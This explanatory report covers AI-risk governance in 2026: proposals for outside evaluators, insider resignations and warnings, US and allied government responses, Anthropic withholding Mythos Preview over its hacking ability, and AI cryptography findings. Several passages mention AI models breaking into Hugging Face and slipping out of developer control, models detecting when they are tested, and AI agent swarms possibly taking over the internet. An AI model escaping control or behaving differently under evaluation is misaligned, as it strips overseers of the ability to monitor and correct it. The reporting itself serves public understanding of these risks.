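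Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first report concerning findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the company's response. If the problem were serious or remained unresolved, the evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, they could send a largely uncensored report to a government body. The public would get a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from it, but not findings that were merely embarrassing.

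An evaluator with this access could investigate a vague concern that an employee would struggle to prove, and take it to the board without needing the company's permission. But the evaluator may want to be invited back or hired, and may grow friendly with the staff. To reduce these pressures, Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and imposing a waiting period before they can join a company they have assessed.

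Reporting to government is the hardest step to secure while participation is voluntary, because a company may refuse to host evaluators who could report it to officials. Evaluators who go to officials anyway also can't rely on SB 53 for protection. Charnock and colleagues therefore want the contract to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and forbid retaliation by the developer or the evaluators' employer.

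## What happens when insiders warn the public?

AI company employees who get no answer from their managers, or don't expect one, can warn the public directly. Several have done so since 2023, with similar messages and very different results. One resignation post drew about 150 times as many views in its first two days as another had drawn seven months earlier, though both writers were leaving the same company.

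| Warning | Date | Message | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | May 2023 | AI could cause a catastrophe | Worldwide news coverage |
| One-sentence extinction statement | May 2023 | Extinction risk should be a global priority | Heads of the major AI companies signed |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | Products came before safety | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in two days |
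| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | July 2026 | The US should help develop ways to slow AI | 1,134 signatories at launch |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 150 million views in two days |

### From Hinton to Sharma

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google so that he could speak freely. He had once thought general AI was decades away, but no longer did. Lichtenberg recalls that Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

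Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat preventing extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of all the major AI companies signed it. Two months earlier, another open letter had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk was the only company leader to sign that letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* By October 2025, none of the company leaders had signed a newer statement that called for restrictions on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

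Executives may have thought a pause would be premature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or hacking. But signing something that doesn't commit a company to any action is weak evidence of how seriously its leader takes the danger.

Eight days after the extinction statement, the British government announced an international summit on AI safety. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before the statement came out, so it can't have started the government's interest, though it may have helped bring about the summit.

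Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." His complaint was about one company's priorities, and many people saw that month's departures from OpenAI as the aftermath of a boardroom quarrel. Mrinank Sharma's warning was broader and vaguer than Leike's.

Sharma drew a small audience in February 2026. In the same week, an entrepreneur named Matt Shumer compared the moment to the eve of the pandemic and got 56 million views in 36 hours, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Shumer wrote about what AI would do to readers' own jobs and lives, which may explain more of the gap than whether the public was ready to listen.

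### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking to prepare a way to slow down, not to slow down immediately.

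Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories turned to government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two companies is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slowed down. A law that binds the two companies solves this problem between them, but not between them and a Chinese company that the law can't reach.

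### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years researching the first stage of model training at OpenAI and, for the last four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that senior people who chose sensible words for the press expressed fear in private. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of staying quiet.

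Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the same day. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade got most of the attention, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* mistakenly attributed it to the researcher who quit. Hubinger also wrote that the company was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". This statement is more informative about Anthropic than the estimate, because the person in charge of this work is in a good position to know whether a plan exists.

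Coxon had expected people to call his warning a marketing stunt, and denied in the post that it was one. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned OpenAI equity, but he had accused OpenAI too, which was unlikely to raise its share price.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He was also alarmed that models were becoming harder to monitor and routinely detected when people were testing them. His post had gone further, accusing both companies of already acting irresponsibly. The two statements are consistent only if taking part in the race is irresponsible, however careful the company.

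The post encouraged people inside the companies to say openly what they had been saying privately. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times. Six people told The New York Times that staff were pressing top executives for a pause. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke up under their own names.

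Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming extreme, and called September "a bit of a dam break". If he is right, the sudden run of statements shows that researchers had become more willing to speak publicly, and is much weaker evidence that the danger had suddenly grown.

The companies answered on 9 September. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company would slow or stop systems that it couldn't properly safeguard. Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases together. The word "lawful" mattered because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

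Politicians from both US parties responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new regulatory agency. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The US administration was less receptive. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

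### Did Coxon frighten people without telling them what to do?

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the journalist Emily Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no decision that had gone wrong and no law to pass. A friend who covers the arts had asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini could find no answer in Coxon's post. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, since he had revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* urged Congress to pay attention but called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

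These critics are right that Coxon's post gave people who doubted the danger little new evidence, apart from the fact that he had given up his shares and that colleagues agreed with him. But part of their criticism rests on the assumption that he was hiding proof of misconduct, and by his own account he had seen none at Anthropic. He objected to the race, which was public knowledge. He also addressed his appeal to other researchers, who already knew the details and could change conditions at their companies or leave.

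Forlini acknowledges that a post without details may have made it easier for others to speak, because they didn't have to prove a case first. Other people supplied some of the missing proposals. Pachocki called for safety rules that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce, and Amodei published a plan four days after Coxon's post.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If no swarm has done so by September 2027, when the 12 months end, people will still be able to argue about whether one could have.

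According to Anderson Morris in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, Amodei's plan had three steps. Independent reviewers would work inside the leading companies, the companies would agree on safety standards, and countries would cooperate on the risks. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to safeguard their models, but did not ask them to stop training. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

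Other AI leaders expressed support within hours, some more concretely than others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also host such reviewers. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for his company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the "details need working through", as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

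Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but didn't think the industry could restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter summary of the article, he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would delay its IPO until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead with its IPO in November, and it was the largest in history.

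David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He acknowledged that he had not seen what they had seen in the laboratory, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also said they had a selfish motive for slowing down, because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

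Sacks was right that a company can slow down by itself, as OpenAI had already done in August, but it can't do so for long without losing its lead. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks, and called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. If slowing down is worthwhile only when it lasts a year or two, no company can do it alone and stay ahead.

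Amodei announced the delay in a second essay, which turned the September plan into proposals for Congress. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside evaluators. The government could halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, so that AI couldn't improve itself faster than people could check it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

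Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates usually answer that small models can also be dangerous if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

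The strength of Sacks's objection depends on who would have to comply. California's SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, and a federal law that did the same would spare most of the firms he was worried about. His objection would be strong if the federal law covered every customised model.

A company's lobbying is better evidence of its sincerity than an essay is. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores complained that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against what they say in public, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki's call for outside auditors is hard to reconcile with this lobbying, unless OpenAI objected to the details of those bills or to states making the rules.

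### Trump, from "hoax" to guardrails

President Trump first responded to the September warnings on the 13th, when he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He also said "we can put guardrails". The next day he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to WHDH's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed in a phone call that there was too much alarm.

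Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance found it "a bit weird" that companies were begging for rules, as Financial Express reported in *‘Fear plays into China's hands’* (2026). A company may have asked for rules because it expected to do well under them, because it was frightened, or both.

On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an accord at the White House that calls for risk assessments, internal checks and outside reviews. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it was voluntary and apparently had no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He asked it to coordinate federal policy,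 keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests, but gave it no stated role in enforcing the accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority he would have, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

In early November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections, Trump told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" and was ready to work with the Democrats on safeguards. He still opposed any rule that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports.

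On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News reports disagree about what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The second version seems to leave more room for an American law. In both, he then rejects anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

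Trump's tone changed more than his position. He had mentioned guardrails the day before he called the danger a hoax, and he opposed strong regulation throughout. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

### Separating sequence from cause

Amodei's essay, the accord and the task force all came within four weeks of Coxon's post, but the post did not necessarily cause them, since much of what followed had started earlier. Amodei had signed the July letter, and Altman was discussing the need to slow down that same month. Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. Amodei's two main reasons for caution did not include the resignation, though the post may have affected when he published his essay and how many people read it.

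The break-in at Hugging Face probably mattered more to the companies. It gave them a concrete failure to explain and led OpenAI to pause some of its training. It also made Coxon's warning easier to believe, because readers in September 2026 had just read about an AI system slipping out of its developer's control, something readers in May 2024 had to imagine.

Opposition to data centres gave politicians a separate reason to respond, and a senator could gain from criticising AI companies without thinking much about extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict new sites over the summer.

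Publicity may also have helped Coxon, who gave a round of interviews on the day he posted. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, a column hostile to Anthropic, Wilcox (2026) says that a communications firm sought interviews for him. If so, chance would explain less of the size of his audience.

The planned share offerings could have made companies either more or less willing to warn the public. A company about to sell shares wants to look responsible and may want to disclose its risks, but talk of slowing down frightens investors. Shares in AI companies fell worldwide on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Rivalry with China consistently favoured moving quickly. Bessent, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson all gave it as a reason not to impose a pause, and it helps explain why little legislation followed despite all the attention.

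Comparing three months in 2026 gives a rough idea of how these causes combined. In February, Sharma resigned when there had been no recent break-in, and little changed. In July, the break-in happened without a famous resignation, and the staff letter and then a pause at OpenAI followed. September had both, along with the rival chief executives' joint call, and the White House accord followed. This pattern fits the view that the break-in prompted the companies to act and the publicity prompted the politicians. But three months is a very small sample, and AI improved between them. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

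MeriTalk does report a direct link for one step. It says Trump announced the task force in response to calls for more safeguards, which came from company leaders as well as Coxon. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) also mentions pressure from voters who feared for their jobs. The November remarks are even harder to attribute to the warnings, because an election had just given Trump's opponents more power.

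### Experiments on what persuades people

Experiments can separate influences that occur together in news events, because researchers randomly assign who receives which message. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to e-mail more than 7,300 US state legislators either a story about AI, expert information, or a more general message as a control. They measured engagement, such as whether legislators clicked on the links. Stories and expert information each raised engagement by roughly 30% compared with the general message.

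This result qualifies the criticism of Coxon. A personal story without technical evidence can apparently catch a legislator's attention as well as an expert's facts can. But clicking a link takes only a few seconds, and a 30% increase can be small in absolute terms. If 20 legislators in 1,000 would have clicked the link in the general message (an invented figure), a 30% increase would add six more. The experiment didn't test whether any of them would write or support a bill, the stage where the critics thought details would matter.

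People also disagree about whether talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI already does. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers objected that the letter calling for a six-month pause focused on hypothetical threats and ignored present misuse. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Across three online experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then rated their concerns.

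The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that one fear replaces another in a reader's mind. It doesn't show what happens after months of coverage, or in a legislature, where time is limited. A committee that uses its hearings to discuss extinction has fewer left for the effects of chatbots on children, even if its members worry about both.

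## How do governments respond when a developer calls its own model dangerous?

Officials responded much faster to a warning about one particular model in April 2026 than to the general warnings that September, which led to little more than a voluntary accord and a task force. On the day Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve gathered the heads of the largest American banks. By the end of June, President Trump had signed an executive order on such models, and the White House had asked OpenAI to hold one back.

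### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected other developers to match Claude Mythos Preview soon, and feared some would be less careful about who used their models. It therefore gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the worst flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April, with up to $100 million worth of free use for participants. The company planned to release equally capable models once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

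Anthropic thought AI would help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but it worried about the period before that happened. It cited the precedent of fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but the tools are now a standard defence.

Anthropic's best evidence was a comparison between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, its previous top model. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic tested whether the model could turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched these flaws, so the attacks would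 have failed against an up-to-date browser.

In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 5, an attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found it and several dozen other flaws cost less than $20,000.

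Anthropic was less concerned about the number of flaws than about the model's ability to combine small steps into complete attacks, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described as the company's greatest concern in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Engineers with no security training had asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had that exact text in April, but a match doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

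Anthropic also said the model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. Security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic paid the contractors and sent them the flaws that looked most severe, so that rate may not hold for the thousands of unchecked reports.

### The response in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the bank chiefs at the Treasury on 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. The heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo were among those summoned. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering,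 which made the meeting easier to arrange than the headlines implied.

As far as the public record shows, the officials were relying on Anthropic's word. The company had briefed the government before the announcement, but no outside body had published a test. None of Anthropic's examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser attack that let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

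Officials had some reason to distrust Anthropic, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and the two sides were fighting in court. They may have asked banks to check their defences because they found the warning convincing anyway, but such a request takes so little effort that even a doubtful warning could justify it.

The warning also matched banks' long-standing fear of an outage of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Banks had spent years working with officials on alternatives. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that banks' warnings about advanced AI drew Bessent into AI policy that spring. Fedwire carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives can't handle all of its transactions. Anthropic's announcement made this old problem more urgent, and it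 might have had less effect in an industry that wasn't already worried about such a failure.

Three days after the meeting, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until "our officials have figured everything out". This made the restriction sound like a concession to the government, whereas Anthropic had presented it as its own decision. The talks with officials could have influenced the decision under either account.

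Authorities abroad reacted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement that named no company but warned businesses and governments to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

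The US government's first lasting measure was *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also gave the Treasury the lead in setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

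BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, so the final figure looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long testing takes. The order also ruled out using its review process to create a compulsory licence for new models.

### OpenAI's turn

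The 60 days would end on 1 August, but OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in June. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic's warning about Mythos had given officials a standard for judging OpenAI's model.

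OpenAI had been briefing the government on the model for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI proposed names, and officials responded to them. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a full launch, but it objected to making such reviews routine. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that these reviews keep the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

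GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model. The test result was therefore compatible with OpenAI's and the government's caution, but it didn't require a limited launch.

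CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, then tested the model, and Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company made "many changes" after exchanges with officials, whose technical abilities he called impressive. If so, the review did more than delay the launch, but the remark doesn't show how much safer the changes made the model. Altman also had good reason to flatter officials who would review his company's next model.

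The request controlled who could use GPT-5.6 but not how OpenAI tested its models internally, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in that July.

### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

In the spring, people argued publicly about whether Mythos Preview deserved so much alarm, and the experiences of two well-known software projects seemed to support opposite answers. One project was curl, a data-transfer program used in phones, cars and servers around the world. Someone with access to the model scanned curl's code and, on 6 May, sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" security flaws.

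After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities and rated it low severity. Three of the others were false positives, and one was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was much better at finding flaws than the AI tools he already used.

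Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 security flaws in Firefox 150 after trying an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a company post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Opus 4.6 had earlier helped it find 22 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. The website Corsummit reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

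Not all of the 271 bugs would have let an attacker take over a computer. *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs* reports that some were weaknesses in a backup layer of defence, which matter only if an attacker has already got past another layer. It also reports that Mozilla's custom software, which let the model run tests and check its own findings, was central to the result. The jump from 22 to 271 therefore doesn't measure the improvement in the model alone.

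The number of flaws a scan finds depends on how many are left as well as on the quality of the tool. A hypothetical tool that catches 80% of flaws would find four in a program with five left and 240 in a program with 300 left. Curl has only about 176,000 lines of code, experts had audited it repeatedly, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. A very good tool and a mediocre one might therefore both have found almost nothing in it. Firefox is far larger, and it has to run code from any website a user visits.

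Stenberg acknowledged that the first AI tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might be better on other software. A fairer comparison would give each tool the same budget and a copy of curl from before any of the AI scans. Even that would be imperfect, because the fixes may be in newer models' training data.

The curl scan also did not test whether the model could turn flaws into complete attacks, which was Anthropic's main worry. It only looked for flaws, and a project with one minor flaw offers little material for such a test.

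Stenberg and Mozilla reported different numbers but described the bugs in similar ways. Stenberg wrote that AI tools find new examples of familiar mistakes, and that any project that hasn't used them will probably find a huge number of flaws once it does. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The important change was how quickly and cheaply someone could find so many.

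The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks. One test simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute called this a step up in a field where models were already improving quickly.

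The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model could attack a small, weakly protected network once it was inside, but the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed the institute's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May a newer version passed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on the first simulation. The second simulation is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

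By then Anthropic no longer had a clear lead. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat that trend. OpenAI then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The public could use Sol, with safeguards, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This supports Anthropic's prediction that similar models would soon follow, but it also means defenders had only a short head start.

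Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Maintainers have to fix these flaws before the head start does any good. In October Anthropic opened its advanced hacking tools to more security professionals, with three levels of access.

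The independent results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance, especially in carrying out attacks, but they don't show how much damage an open release would have done. The curl result gives good reason to doubt that the model was far better than other tools at finding flaws in every program, but it is weak evidence that withholding the model was a stunt.

### The cryptography request in December

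The dispute over curl was possible because Stenberg could inspect the findings. In December, almost nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and governments could see the two companies' findings. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The New York Times then reported that the agency had also asked the two companies to pause their research on breaking codes.

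The reported request allowed small, defined teams to continue working in close coordination with the NSA, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about the request.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a LessWrong post that copies an Axios article, traces the alarm to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Axios could not establish whether every company had paused.

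On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the statement as an apparent sign that testing was continuing.

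Outsiders had been able to check an earlier discovery of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic used Mythos Preview in July to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents. The attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards competition the next day, which is strong confirmation of the finding because they had every reason to defend their own work.

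The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack that recovers a HAWK secret key is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it works. A subtle speedup is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the real system.

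The public has no code or theorem to examine for the December findings. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offered some confirmation, saying that there had been a discovery and that it was "new" and "valid". The companies are also moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which is some evidence for the findings because the move would be costly to make just to support a false claim.

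Rumours spread because the findings were secret. Anthropic had published unrelated theoretical papers on cryptography on 30 November, and many people confused these with the findings. On 4 December, a hoax about a proof that would have undermined much of today's encryption spread so widely that a senior OpenAI researcher had to deny it, as Zvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

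Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, objected to slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argued for careful disclosure, but thought nobody could assume that such discoveries would stay within one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers come to trust a system by trying to break it and failing, so stopping the attempts would leave weaknesses for others to find. *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that she did not think the findings showed current encryption was failing.

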